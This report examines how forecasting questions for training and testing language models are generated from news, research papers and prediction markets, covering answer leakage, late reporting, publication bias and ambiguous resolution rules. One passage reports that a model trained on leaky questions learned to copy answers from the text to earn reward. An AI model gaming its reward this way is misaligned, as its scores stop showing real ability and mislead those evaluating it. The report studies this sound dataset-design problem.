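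To remove leaked answers, Llama-4-Maverick first compares the background and each part of the criteria with the answer, and replaces revealing details with generic or invented ones, such as "Jane Doe" for a name. This fixed about 90% of the leaks. A program then searches for the exact answer and discards any question that still contains it. The rewriting instructions leave the title unchanged, so only this search can catch leaks there.

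Rewriting saves most of the questions that leak the answer. If 40% of the 157,260 selected questions leaked it, that is about 63,000, and the whole stage discarded only 6,760. A model would then have had to remove the answer from about 56,000 of the remaining 150,500 questions, and the quality of those 56,000 depends on how thoroughly it did so.

A search for the exact text of an answer misses hints that don't name it. One question in the validation set, which Chandak and colleagues used to compare design choices, asks who will give Harvard a week to hand over records on its exchange visitors. The answer is Marco Rubio, who was the US Secretary of State. The background doesn't name him, but it mentions that the Secretary of State periodically issues such directives. Before training, the forecaster answered Kristi Noem, the Secretary of Homeland Security. After training, it answered Rubio,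 citing the background's reference to the Secretary of State. Chandak and colleagues present this as improved reasoning, but the model also learned to use a clue that a real forecaster would not have had.

Wording can also reveal later events without revealing the answer. A question in the test set asks what name the new pope will take on his election on May 8, 2025. Forecasters in this test could read articles only up to a month before the resolution date, and Pope Francis did not die until April 21. The question therefore tells them that the papacy will soon fall vacant and when the election will end. The name, Leo XIV, remains hard to guess, but the same kind of detail could make another question much easier. (This differs from logical leakage, in which the mere fact that someone selected the question points to the answer.)

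Chandak and colleagues tested how much the filtering matters by training Qwen3-8B on three sets with the same settings:

| Training questions | Effect on the forecaster |
|---|---|
| 30,000 without any filtering | Worse than before training |
| 30,000 after removing answer leakage | Better |
| 10,000 after every filter | Better still, with a third of the data and training steps |

They tentatively attribute the damage to the model learning a shortcut. If the answer is often in the text, the model can earn a reward by copying a name from it without reasoning about the event. This doesn't work on clean questions, where there is no answer to copy. Leakage is therefore worse than ordinary noise, since a larger leaky set would only reinforce the shortcut.

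The comparison between the two improved models is harder to interpret because the fully filtered questions all came from Forbes and had passed several filters. The benefit could come from checking questions against the article, choosing the best question, removing numbers or changing the source. The drop after training on unfiltered questions is the more reliable finding, because removing leakage alone turned it into a gain.

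### Late reporting

News articles often describe events that happened weeks or months before. Chandak and colleagues therefore ask the writer to propose a resolution date, and then set

resolution date = the earlier of the proposed date and the publication date.

If the writer proposes a deadline at the end of the year, the rule moves it back to the article's publication date, when the answer was evidently available. If the event happened in March according to the article, the writer can propose March, and the rule keeps that date.

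The rule fails when the article omits the event's date. Suppose a laboratory announces a discovery on March 3, and a magazine describes it on May 20 without mentioning when it was announced. The question gets a resolution date of May 20. A forecaster who may read articles published at least a month before that date can find the announcement in the March newspapers instead of predicting it. The one-month gap prevents this only if the article appears within a month of the event.

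Longer errors appear to be common. For their test set, Chandak and colleagues had Grok 4.1 Fast, an xAI model with web search, find the earliest date on which each answer was known. On average, only about 70% of the original dates were within a month of the date it found. The test questions came from a stronger model than the training questions did. They left the training set's dates uncorrected because of the cost.

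A wrong date mostly wastes a training question, because the model practices finding an answer instead of predicting one, but in a test it inflates the score. Chandak and colleagues argue that late reporting should not affect comparisons between models, because all of them get the same easy questions. This is plausible if the models read the same articles, but less so if their knowledge cutoffs differ, because the true date may fall before one model's cutoff and after another's.

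### A stricter set for testing

Chandak and colleagues generated the evaluation questions with OpenAI's o4-mini-high, which cost about ten times as much as DeepSeek-v3 but followed the instructions better. It produced the 207 validation questions from 500 Guardian articles, a yield of 41%, whereas only 21% of the training articles led to a question in the final set.

For the test set, the same model wrote 1,000 questions about May to August 2025, 200 from each of Al Jazeera English, Time, The Independent, Fox News and NDTV. None of these outlets supplied training articles, so a forecaster could not do well merely by learning the habits of Forbes or the Hindustan Times. Three further filters reduced the set to 302:

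- Grok 4.1 Fast tried to answer each question five times using web search, and 85% of the questions passed because it was right in most of its attempts. This removes wrong answers, but also correct ones that are difficult to find online, so it favors widely reported events.
- Chandak and colleagues kept only questions whose earliest resolution date, as found by the search model, fell within the test period. The figure they give for this stage is 64%.
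- They then read the remaining questions themselves and rejected about half.

The reviewers rejected questions with several possible answers, such as which company will invest in a firm that attracted more than one investor. They also rejected questions about scheduled events that had not yet taken place, which would have excluded the COP30 question. Finally, they rejected questions about purely local matters and questions that mainly test existing knowledge. For example, anyone who knows a company's current chief executive can answer a question about who will step down from that job.

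Fewer than half of the training questions may be defective, since a question about village politics can still have a correct answer. But reviewers also found ambiguous questions and questions about announced plans or established facts among drafts that had already passed the model's checks and a web search. The training set never went through such a review, and its printed samples include the same kinds of fault.

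The date correction also left the test set less balanced across months. It began with roughly equal numbers of questions per month and ended with 94 from May but only 47 from August, which Chandak and colleagues attribute to the way they handled late reports. Producing the test set cost about $800, excluding the reviewers' time. This works out to $2.65 for each question kept, more than 60 times the cost of a training question.

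### New versions in 2026

Any fixed set of questions goes out of date as new models appear, so Chandak and colleagues published their pipeline as well as the questions. Others have since run versions of the pipeline on later news.

*QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) reverses the rule against numeric answers, using 1,000 questions that all have them and that resolve between September 2025 and January 2026. Forecasters can search articles from January to August 2025 and must give a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true figure. None of the eleven models' ranges contained it that often. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest, at 79.1%.

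Late reporting affects this set too. One of the three sample questions asks how much climate finance developed countries have agreed to provide each year by 2035, but governments had already settled on $300 billion in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed death toll, by October 2025, of an Air India crash in June, and the figure of 260 was public by July. Qin and Andriushchenko meant to filter out questions that a forecaster could answer by recalling or looking up a fact, but these two remained in the set. A correct range should be easier to give for such questions, so the models may do worse on true forecasts than the published results suggest.

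Ye, Zhang and colleagues (*ALPHABET*, 2026) generated a new set of 52,183 questions, the same number as in OpenForesight, with resolution dates from August 2025 to February 2026. GLM-4.5-Air, the model they wanted to train, came out in July 2025, so it could not answer correctly dated questions from memory. They used the set only to reproduce Chandak and colleagues' training method for comparison, and trained their own system on 1,028 Polymarket events.

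The reproduced method improved GLM-4.5-Air's Brier score on one benchmark, from 0.612 to 0.583, but worsened it on another, from 0.731 to 0.765. These scores cover several possible answers per question and run from 0 to 2, so they are not comparable with the yes/no scores given earlier. Ye and colleagues' own system did better on both benchmarks. They think the reproduced method gained less because it trained the model on preselected passages rather than on searching for evidence itself. The two methods also differ in their rewards and in how they report probabilities, so the comparison provides little evidence about whether questions from news articles are worse for training than questions from prediction markets.

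## Writing questions from research papers and research agendas

Many failed experiments are never published, and successful ones can take months or years to appear, whereas newspapers report failed bills as well as passed ones. Research also has no official source that records whether an idea worked, as a court records a verdict. The only evidence for a new way of training a model is the scores that its inventors report, on tests they chose. Someone who writes forecasting questions from research must therefore decide what counts as the outcome and allow for outcomes that nobody reports.

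### Yes/no questions from published successes

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes CUSP, a set of forecasting questions based on 4,760 advances between January 2024 and March 2026. Most of the advances came from prominent AI papers and papers in *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. OpenAI's GPT-4o divided each abstract into problem, method and result, then drafted questions about whether the advance would happen, by what method and when. After checks by another model and human review, 17,429 questions remained.

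The source papers all report successes, so questions drafted directly from them would all have the answer yes. To get some with the answer no, Wu and colleagues had the model alter the claims. One paper described compounds that favor a particular step in activating the opioid receptor. In mice, they strengthened the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl without worsening the drugs' effects on breathing and the heart. The altered question was whether a method would favor the same step *without* strengthening pain relief, and the recorded answer is no. This answer is less certain than the original yes, because one team's different finding doesn't rule out that another team published the altered result by the deadline.

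None of the six models answered more than 52.6% of the yes/no questions correctly. Answering no every time would have scored 57%, because 3,656 of the 6,411 questions contain altered claims. The way Wu and colleagues built the set explains some of the errors. GPT-5.4 answered no to the true opioid claim because such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by a given date. That reasoning is sound for a claim picked at random, but the true claims in CUSP all come from papers that had established them. GPT-5.4 answered yes to the altered claim, citing the amount of preclinical work under way on related questions. Given the same evidence, people scored 73% on 100 AI advances, against 52.5% for GPT-4o, by then an old model. However, many of the results were already public, and the study relied on participants to skip any they recognized.

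The date questions have a similar problem, because the set cannot include advances that have yet to happen, such as one that takes until 2028. Even a well-calibrated forecaster would therefore look too pessimistic about the advances in the set. All six models tended to predict later dates than the actual ones, by a median of four months to more than two years depending on the model. Always guessing the average date of the events beat every model, but that guess requires knowing which period the set covers.

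### Which of two ideas scores better

Papers do report some failures, namely the methods that did worse than the paper's own. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) used these comparisons to write questions about which of two ideas wins on more benchmarks. For example, a forecaster reads descriptions of two ways to jailbreak a model (get it to ignore its safety training) and predicts which will succeed more often.

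Claude 3.5 Sonnet extracted the goal, the competing ideas and their scores from conference papers, mainly from the results tables. Papers often describe rival methods briefly and sometimes unfairly, so the pipeline fetched each rival's original paper and summarized that instead. It paired only ideas from the same paper, because scores from different papers may reflect different settings. An idea that won on four of five benchmarks counted as the better one. Wen and colleagues dropped ties and pairs with fewer than three benchmarks, which left 6,000 pairs for training and 1,585 for testing. At least one idea in each test pair appeared after June 1, 2024, the knowledge cutoff of GPT-4.1, the main model they trained.

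The most common mistake in reading numbers from tables was to confuse whether a higher or lower value is better. A high attack success rate, for instance, is good in a paper about attacks but bad in one about defenses. Student annotators corrected the test set and then cross-checked samples of 400 pairs in four rounds, over which the share of wrong labels fell from 11% to 2.5%. The training pairs had no such check, so more than one in ten may name the wrong winner.

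Fine-tuning (further training) on the 6,000 pairs raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 51.9% to 77%. On 45 pairs from language research, the fine-tuned system scored 64.4%, while the majority vote of five experts scored 48.9%. The difference is only seven pairs, so the true advantage could be much smaller or larger.

Including the methods that lost in a paper's comparisons reduces publication bias but does not remove it. Researchers choose which rivals to include, and their own newer method usually wins, so a model could score well just by spotting the newer idea. Wen and colleagues found similar accuracy on pairs that the newer idea won and pairs that it lost. They also tested the system on 35 unreleased ideas that researchers had carried out for another study, and it scored 63.6%. Failures missing from published papers may explain part of the drop from 77%, but the set is small and some of its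 ideas came from an AI system.

In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) built a larger set of 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards, which rank methods by their scores on one benchmark. Their question is narrower because it concerns only which idea scores higher on a particular benchmark. A fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters was right on 77.1% of the test pairs, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. However, leaderboards mix scores from different papers, which Wen and colleagues avoided, so the idea with the higher score is not necessarily the better one. The set also omits pairs whose scores differ by less than 0.8 standard deviations. When Mule and colleagues checked the test ideas by hand, about 8% of the descriptions were wrong and another 4% were incomplete.

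Their main test is not strictly a test of forecasting. They divided the ideas within each period instead of by date, so a model's original training data may include the test results. A separate set of 705 pairs uses results papers from 2024 or later to reduce this risk.

Some questions ask for the result itself. In *Look Before you Leap* (2025), models estimate a benchmark score from a description of the experiment. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) uses more than 2,600 experiment records instead of papers. Such records can include failed runs that no paper would mention, but outsiders can seldom access them. *SciPredict* (2026) covers 405 outcomes in physics, biology and chemistry. Human experts were right about 5% of the time on outcomes they considered unpredictable without doing the experiment, and about 80% of the time on those they considered most predictable. Question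 writers could use such ratings to drop unpredictable outcomes.

### Authors, citations and topics

Bibliographic records can settle other questions with very little judgment. *PRESCIENCE* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) sets seven tasks using 98,000 AI papers posted between October 2023 and September 2025. Six can be answered from the records: who will co-write a paper with its first author, which earlier papers will influence it, how many citations it will collect in a year, which papers later work will cite together, how the shares of topics will change, and how the shares of pairs of topics will change. Negative outcomes are included too, since an uncited paper has a count of zero.

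In *Proof of Time*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) assembled more than 30,000 questions about citations, conference awards, leaderboard scores and the fields in which professors will publish next. They call their approach semi-verifiable because anyone can check a citation count, but it is only a proxy for the quality of an idea.

### Ideas that later papers resemble

*Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares a forecaster's written ideas with later papers, because results tables and citation records don't show whether a field took up an idea described in words. Its benchmark, IdeaForecastBench, has 624 episodes, one for each combination of 52 machine-learning topics and 12 monthly forecast dates. In each episode, the forecaster sees earlier papers on the topic and proposes up to five ideas. The evaluator then looks for those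 ideas in papers that appear by the end of the third month after the forecast month, an average of about 313 papers per episode.

For each idea, a program retrieves the ten papers with the closest embeddings. A judge model scores each paper from 0 to 3 on whether it addresses the same problem (P), uses the same method (M) and carries out the specific core of the idea (S). It counts as a match if

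P + M ≥ 5 and S ≥ 2.

Each paper can count for only one idea. One forecast, for example, was an automated search for jailbreaks that plans its tactics over several turns of conversation. A model gave a paper on a system that chooses among seven known attacks scores of 3, 2 and 2, which counted as a match. It gave another paper, on a system that discovers its own attacks, scores of 3, 2 and 1, which was one point too low to match.

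The main score is the share of episodes in which at least one of the five ideas matched. Every model did best when it forecast from a one-paragraph summary of recent work. GPT-4.1 scored 75.6% this way, compared with 48.7% when it read recent abstracts directly. The table gives the scores for forecasts made from the summary under two judges, and a rating of how broad the ideas were, from 0 (narrowest) to 12 (broadest). The last row is a forecaster that Li and colleagues trained for the task. It does not use the summary.

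| Forecaster | Score, GPT-4.1-mini as judge | Score, Qwen3.5-9B as judge | Breadth of ideas |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 75.6% | 82.2% | 3.58 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.9% | 96.8% | 6.58 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 95.4% | 97.3% | 6.48 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 53.2% | 49.8% | Not rated |
| Trained forecaster | 54.5% | 29.6% | Not listed |

Changing the judge nearly halves the trained forecaster's score. Technical failures explain part of the drop, because the Qwen judge returned no usable judgments in 72 of that forecaster's episodes. Counting all 72 as successes would raise the score only to about 41%, though failures on individual papers in other episodes may explain more of the drop. Li and colleagues treat all the Qwen judge's scores as provisional. Changing the match threshold has less effect on the comparison between models. Requiring S ≥ 3 reduces Qwen2.5-7B's lead over GPT-4.1 from 19.2 to 16.3 percentage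 points.

Breadth is the more serious problem. The forecaster, not a question writer, chooses the event, so it can raise its score by being vague. When GPT-4.1-mini rated the breadth of 832 ideas without seeing any later papers, the narrowest group matched 20.5% of the time and the broadest 40.6%. Raising the threshold does not correct for this, because a paper can carry out a vague idea perfectly. Li and colleagues cannot tell how much of the Qwen2.5 models' lead comes from breadth, but a small, older model beating GPT-4.1 by 19 points is a reason to distrust the measure.

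Human judgments of matches are not reliable either. In an earlier experiment, eight annotators agreed only slightly more often than chance would predict (Fleiss' kappa of 0.135). It might be better for a separate question writer to set the ideas in advance and for every forecaster to estimate how likely each one is to match. Forecasters would then need to give vague ideas high probabilities, and would no longer get extra credit for proposing them.

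In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) use a graded score instead of a threshold. A model writes a research proposal, and GPT-4.1-mini rates its similarity to each of the ten closest papers from 2025 conferences. The highest rating is the proposal's score. They trained models on 2,823 examples from 2024 and tested them on 819 from 2025. Their best model scored 69.7, compared with 63.0 without this training.

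However, the prompt includes a research question taken from one of the later papers. The untrained model scored 62.6 with that question alone and 51.3 with the earlier papers alone. Much of the similarity may come from knowing which question someone went on to study, which a real forecaster would not know. Expert reviewers preferred the trained model's proposals to ones derived from published papers in 25 of 60 comparisons, and preferred the ones derived from papers in another 25. This is good evidence that the proposals are sensible, but not that they predict what the field will do.

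Ajith and colleagues give reference points for interpreting the similarity scores in their seventh task, in which a model reads the earlier papers that influenced a future paper and writes that future paper's title and abstract. On their scale of 1 to 10, a paraphrase of the real abstract scores 10, one of the influential earlier papers scores 4.31, and a random paper from the same category scores 1.27. The best system scored 5.86, only about 1.5 points more than it would have scored by copying the abstract of an influential earlier paper.

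*ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) restricts the answers instead. A language model drafted its 500 tasks from papers published before a cutoff, and experts revised and approved them. In a quarter of the tasks, the forecaster gets a fixed list of research directions and picks the one that will gain momentum. This prevents vague answers, but somebody still has to infer from later papers which direction gained momentum. An average of 4.43 neighboring directions per task also count as acceptable.

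### Starting from the plan

Question sets based on publications leave out projects that never led to one. Writing questions from research plans solves this if someone then carries out every plan. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) took this approach with 415 small experiments. AI agents each read one of seven recent papers and registered five follow-up experiments. Each registration included a hypothesis, data, a method and one event, defined as a specific number passing a set threshold. The agents then estimated the probability of each event. Separate agents completed 412 of the experiments, and a program compared the results with the thresholds. The events occurred in 37% of cases. Proposing and running five experiments cost $15 to $24 on average.

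The agents' forecasts had a Brier score of 0.192, compared with 0.240 for a forecast based only on how often events occurred for the other papers. But a question can resolve to no even when the results support the hypothesis. Four agents tested whether a model's own prediction errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and three reviewing models judged that all four results supported the hypothesis. Three of the agents had set the threshold at 5 percentage points and got a yes, while the fourth had set it at 8 and got a no. Some agents also required one end of a confidence interval to pass the threshold. Among experiments that the auditing models judged sound, events with this requirement occurred 22% of the time, compared with 45% for events that required only the estimate to pass.

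Larger studies can work the same way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, people predicted the main result of a randomized trial before it was known. The trial measured whether language models help novices with laboratory tasks. Of the novices with model access, 5.2% completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, and the difference was not significant. The question could be resolved because the organizers published this null result.

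Nobody appears to have published an automated pipeline that starts from written research agendas, the documents in which laboratories or funders set out what they intend to study. Ye and colleagues infer professors' agendas from their publications. *Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) also starts from papers, using a 13-stage pipeline that drafts yes/no questions, filters them by priority and subjects them to adversarial review. A human-written list, *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), suggests one reason why agendas are difficult to use. Its compilers warn that some entries are phrased as forecasting questions but cannot be resolved, and that others are closer to research projects.

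### From an agenda to a question: an illustration

Suppose a research group's agenda for 2027 includes the (invented) sentence "We will study whether training on questions about research makes models better at forecasting world events." The obvious question, whether such training will work, has no definite answer. A usable version could look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Title | If the group publishes both scores by the deadline, will the trained model's Brier score be lower by at least 0.01? |
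| Metric | Average Brier score on at least 500 yes/no questions about world events that resolved after the model's knowledge cutoff |
| Baseline | The same model before this training, with the same prompt and search tools |
| Source | The first paper, preprint or results file from the group that gives both scores; if it covers several models, the largest one counts |
| Deadline | 11:59 pm UTC on March 31, 2028 |
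| Non-publication | Annul this question; a companion question asks whether the group will publish both scores by the deadline |

Under the rule about the largest model, the answer doesn't depend on which of the group's results turns out best. The deadline allows three months for writing up work that finishes at the end of 2027. The threshold is a choice, as in Kanke's experiments, so the writer could ask the same question at several thresholds.

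The rule for what happens if results are not published can matter more than any other part of the question. Suppose the training has a 40% chance of reaching the threshold, and the group would publish 90% of successes by the deadline but only 30% of failures. The chance of a published success is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and the chance of any publication is 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.54.

| If the group publishes nothing | Chance of a yes |
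|---|---|
| The answer is no | 36% |
| The question is annulled | 0.36 / 0.54, or about 67% |
| This cannot happen, because the group has committed to publish either way | 40% |

A forecaster who correctly gives the training a 40% chance of success would therefore be 27 points too low whenever the question isn't annulled, which raises her expected Brier score by about 0.07. Resolving the question as no when the group publishes nothing brings the chance of a yes closer to 40% in this example, but only because most successes get published. If the group published half of its successes, the chance of a yes would fall to 20%. The companion question at least separates a forecast about the group's publishing habits from a forecast about the idea, and the number of annulled questions shows how much evidence is missing. To measure how often ideas work, the writer needs the group to commit to publishing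 its results, or has to pay for the experiment.

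## Finding ambiguous questions before they are used

A question is ambiguous if people who know all the facts could still disagree about its answer, or find that the criteria don't give one. It is best to catch such questions during drafting, because changing the criteria later is unfair to forecasters who relied on the original wording.

### Where ambiguity comes from

The simplest cause of ambiguity is an undefined term. In May 2025, Polymarket opened a market on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit, but didn't define "suit". According to Omelchenko's *Polymarket Caught in Crossfire Over Zelenskyy Suit Bet*, the market would resolve to yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit between May 22 and June 30, as judged by a "consensus of credible reporting". On June 24, he appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers. Some traders called this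 a suit, while others objected that it had no tie or wasn't a matching set.

The rule about reporting did not settle the dispute. Protos' *Polymarket’s $58M Zelenskyy suit bet will be decided today* lists the BBC, Reuters and the New York Post among the outlets that called the outfit a suit, but on July 1 Polymarket announced that no consensus had confirmed it. The two sides also disagreed about what they were supposed to judge. DL News reported that one trader told others the question was whether the media believed it was a suit. His opponents argued about the clothes themselves.

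Polymarket leaves such disputes to UMA, a system in which anyone can put up money to challenge a proposed answer, and holders of UMA's digital token then vote on the answer. In May, UMA had decided that a similar outfit was not a suit, according to The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves*. In July, about 93% of the vote went to "no", and the market closed with that answer after $242 million in trading, according to Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response*.

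Questions can also be ambiguous because they don't name a source, and this is worst when several sources could settle the answer. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (Gu, Kagan and colleagues, 2026) describes a Kalshi market called "What will be the top AI model this month?" One contract paid out if a particular Claude model was "the top-ranked AI model" at 10:00 am Eastern Time on April 30, 2026. The rule specified the time to the minute but not which ranking to use. LMArena, Artificial Analysis and other leaderboards can rank models differently on the same day, so the answer depended on which one Kalshi used. Gu and colleagues excluded the contract from their trading experiment and wrote to Kalshi about contracts of this kind. Later versions name LMArena, which settles the source but narrows the subject from the best AI model to the leader of one ranking.

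A question can give an exact date and still leave its time window unclear. In another Kalshi contract that Gu and colleagues discuss, a yes required the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve to be above 415 million barrels on April 1, 2026. The weekly report used for settlement measures the stock at 7:00 am on Fridays, so the contract depended on the March 27 figure, and forecasters who took "on April 1" literally were predicting a different number. The difference mattered because the reserve held 415.44 million barrels and the government had announced a release of 172 million. Two days before the deadline, a share that paid a dollar for a yes cost 12 cents. After the report showed no change, the price rose to 87 cents.

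FutureSearch barred one-off reports as sources because a named source may never publish the figure. Its example of what to avoid is asking whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion "according to a report published by Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Such a report may omit the total or appear after the deadline, and "or similar" allows two reports with different totals to qualify.

Finally, something may happen that the criteria do not cover. The 2024 World Blitz Chess Championship ended with two declared winners, Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi, but Polymarket's format allowed only one, as *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025) notes. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Per-Market Information Leakage and Order-Flow Skill*, describes a market on whether US forces would enter Iran. Traders knew about a rescue operation involving an F-15E fighter jet but assumed that a rescue did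 not count, and the price of a yes fell to nearly zero. UMA then resolved the market as yes.

### Two different checks

Two of FutureSearch's four verifiers look for these faults, one for ambiguity and the other for whether an agent could settle the question. Each works through a checklist before giving its rating:

| Ambiguity verifier | Resolvability verifier |
|---|---|
| Does every key term have a definition? | Is the source easy to find? |
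| Do dates and times include a year and a time zone? | Is it almost certain to exist when the question resolves? |
| Are numerical cutoffs exact, such as "at least 50%" or "more than 50%"? | Is it free to read, and does it contain the required section or column? |
| Could a technicality produce an answer contrary to the question's spirit? | Can the verifier open it now and report the current value? |
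| Would ten people who read the question and the source agree (0 to 100)? | Could a person settle the question within ten minutes? |

The ambiguity verifier mainly checks whether a question's meaning is clear, while the resolvability verifier mainly checks whether the information needed to answer it is accessible. Suppose the question is whether a senator will endorse a candidate on her own website by a certain date. An agent can easily open the website, but people may disagree about whether a warm remark is an endorsement. This question should pass the resolvability check and fail the ambiguity check.

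A precisely worded question can also be hard for AI agents to resolve. One of FutureSearch's questions was whether the US Treasury would add at least five Venezuela-related people or organizations to its sanctions list under either of two executive orders. Finding the answer requires searching a database, which most AI agents do badly. The question passed both checks, but the agents that later tried to resolve it got it wrong.

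The resolvability verifier's most useful task is to report the source's current value. A model can easily judge a source suitable because its name sounds right, but it cannot report a number from a table that does not exist. This test would catch many sources that do not publish the required figure, but not a source that stops publishing later, as happened during the 2025 government shutdown.

The ambiguity verifier has no comparable test. It has to estimate how many of ten hypothetical readers would agree and identify technicalities by itself. A checklist would probably have caught the missing definition of a suit and the missing AI leaderboard, but it would have been less likely to cover the possibility of two chess champions.

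### What experts found in the remaining questions

FutureSearch then hired expert forecasters to rate 149 questions. The forecasters could accept a question, reject it as trivial or uninteresting, or reject it as ambiguous or otherwise flawed and therefore unlikely to be resolved successfully. They rejected 25 questions (16.8%) as trivial or uninteresting and 12 (8.1%) as flawed. The paper reports that they accepted 122 (75.2%), but 122 must be a misprint, because the three counts would then add up to 159. If they accepted 112, both the total and the percentage are correct.

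Both verifiers had given all 12 of those flawed questions their top rating. A flaw rate of 8.1% suggests that the resolvability verifier's 95% confidence was somewhat too high, though with 149 questions the 95% interval for the flaw rate runs from about 5% to 14%. At 8.1%, the full set of 1,499 would contain about 120 flawed questions.

These ratings cannot show how much the verifiers helped, because experts did not rate the drafts that the verifiers rejected. If 8% of those were flawed too, the checks achieved nothing, but if half were, the checks removed most of the bad questions. Developers of similar pipelines could measure this by having people rate accepted drafts and a sample of rejected ones without knowing which is which.

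FutureSearch describes about 96% of its questions as verifiable and unambiguous, which seems to contradict the experts. That figure comes from a separate sample of 100 questions, three of which had to be annulled. The samples are small enough for chance to explain the difference, but the experts also looked for any question that could go wrong, whereas annulments include only those that did. For example, the suit market would have resolved without dispute, despite its bad wording, if Zelensky had worn his usual military-style clothes until July.

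### Can a model foresee disputes from the rules?

If ambiguity is visible in the wording, a model that reads a market's rules should have some idea whether traders will later dispute the outcome. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, 2026) tested this using 140,582 Polymarket events downloaded by October 27, 2025. Traders had disputed 558 of them. The prompt included nine of the disputed events and three undisputed ones as examples. Four models saw only the rules and timestamps of the other 549 disputed events and 549 randomly chosen undisputed ones, and predicted which had led to disputes, a task where guessing would be right half the time.

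| Model | Correct | Disputed events flagged | Undisputed events flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 57.0% | 34% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 54.1% | 34% | 26% |
| Qwen-Max | 47.3% | 32% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 40.0% | 26% | 46% |

(The last column follows from the precision and recall in the paper.)

Wen, Zhou and Huang conclude that disputes arise mainly because facts keep changing, reports conflict and official confirmation is slow, and that the clarity of the rules is not decisive. They also found that models were much better at reproducing the outcomes of disputes than at foreseeing them.

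A much larger study gives some support to this view. *What Prediction-Market Contracts Reveal at Launch* (Mahrous and Di Pietro, 2026) examined 529,408 Polymarket markets whose dispute history was recorded, and found that traders had disputed 0.31% of them. The rate was 0.40% for markets on whether a cryptocurrency will rise or fall within 15 minutes. These markets all follow one template, so differences in wording can hardly explain why traders disputed some and not others.

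But the experiment by Wen, Zhou and Huang tested only whether four models could predict disputes from the rules. It did not measure the effect of events, so it does not establish that wording matters little. GPT-4o's score of 40% on 1,098 events is also more than six standard errors below chance, which is too low to be bad luck. Reversing all its answers would have given a score of 60%, higher than the best model's. The rules must therefore contain some information about disputes, even if it is only the subject of the market.

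Mahrous and Di Pietro found a pattern that might explain such a result. They compared each disputed market with up to four undisputed ones on the same topic, from the same quarter and with the same type of source. Markets whose rules covered at least one special case, such as a postponement or a tie, had 3.8 times the odds of a dispute. But among markets with such clauses, those that covered more cases had lower odds. They suggest that writers add these clauses when they expect trouble. A model that treated a clause about postponements as a sign of careful drafting would then rate markets with a higher risk of dispute as safe.

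In the same comparison, each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. In a separate analysis, markets with no identifiable source had about five times the odds of a dispute compared with those settled by an automatic data feed. These correlations suggest that wording matters, although complicated subjects may need complicated rules.

Disputes are also a poor proxy for ambiguity. Traders can dispute a clear rule because someone proposed the wrong answer or because they stand to lose money, and an ambiguous rule causes no dispute if the unclear case never arises. If 34% of the disputed markets and 20% of the undisputed ones had ambiguous rules, a perfect detector of ambiguity would flag exactly those markets and score 57%, the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model could therefore get this low score whether it was excellent at detecting ambiguity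 or nearly useless.

The test used finished rules, whose writers had presumably already removed the obvious faults. Model-written drafts probably have more of these easily spotted faults, such as missing time zones, undefined terms and invented sources. The rules may also include clarifications that Polymarket added after a dispute began, since the researchers downloaded the text later. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

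People can use a dispute-risk score to decide which questions to read first, but it is a poor basis for rejecting questions. Mahrous and Di Pietro built a statistical model from features known at launch, including topic and source. It ranked a disputed market above an undisputed one 78% of the time. However, among the 5% of markets with the highest risk scores, only about 1.7% led to a dispute, and that group contained only 27% of all disputes.

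Most disputes like the one over the suit arise when something happens that the criteria don't clearly cover. A verifier could look for such gaps by having one model write a dozen short news reports about how things might turn out, and several others each settle the question using those reports. Any disagreement would point to a gap. A report that Zelensky had worn a dark jacket without a tie would have exposed the problem in May. This method takes more computation than a checklist and finds only the gaps that a model can imagine, but it uses actual answers instead of the ten imaginary readers.

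### Repairing a question one fault at a time

In its instructions, FutureSearch mentions "Will Putin and Zelensky meet before 2026?" as a question that needs a definition of a meeting. The question has other faults too. The table shows illustrative repairs that a writer might have made in early October 2025.

| Change | Fault removed | Cost in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| To meet means to be in the same room at the same time | Undefined term | A video call that ends the war does not count |
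| The meeting must take place between 00:00 UTC on October 15 and 23:59 UTC on December 31, 2025 | Unclear time window | A summit on January 2 counts for nothing |
| At least two of Reuters, the Associated Press and Agence France-Presse must report it | Unnamed source, and possibly conflicting accounts from Moscow and Kyiv | A secret meeting does not count |
| If they have not done so by January 7, 2026, the answer is no | A source that stays silent, since agencies seldom report that a meeting did *not* happen | A meeting that becomes public in February counts as a no |
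| The reports must state that the two men spoke to each other | An unforeseen event: both attend a large dinner and ignore each other | A brief greeting in a corridor may count if they are in the same room |

The first change, "in the same room", is easy to check, but it would have made a dinner with forty other leaders count as a meeting. The last change fixes this but reintroduces a little ambiguity, because agencies may disagree about whether a nod and a word count as speaking. The writer could require a conversation of at least ten minutes, but agencies may not report how long the leaders spoke.

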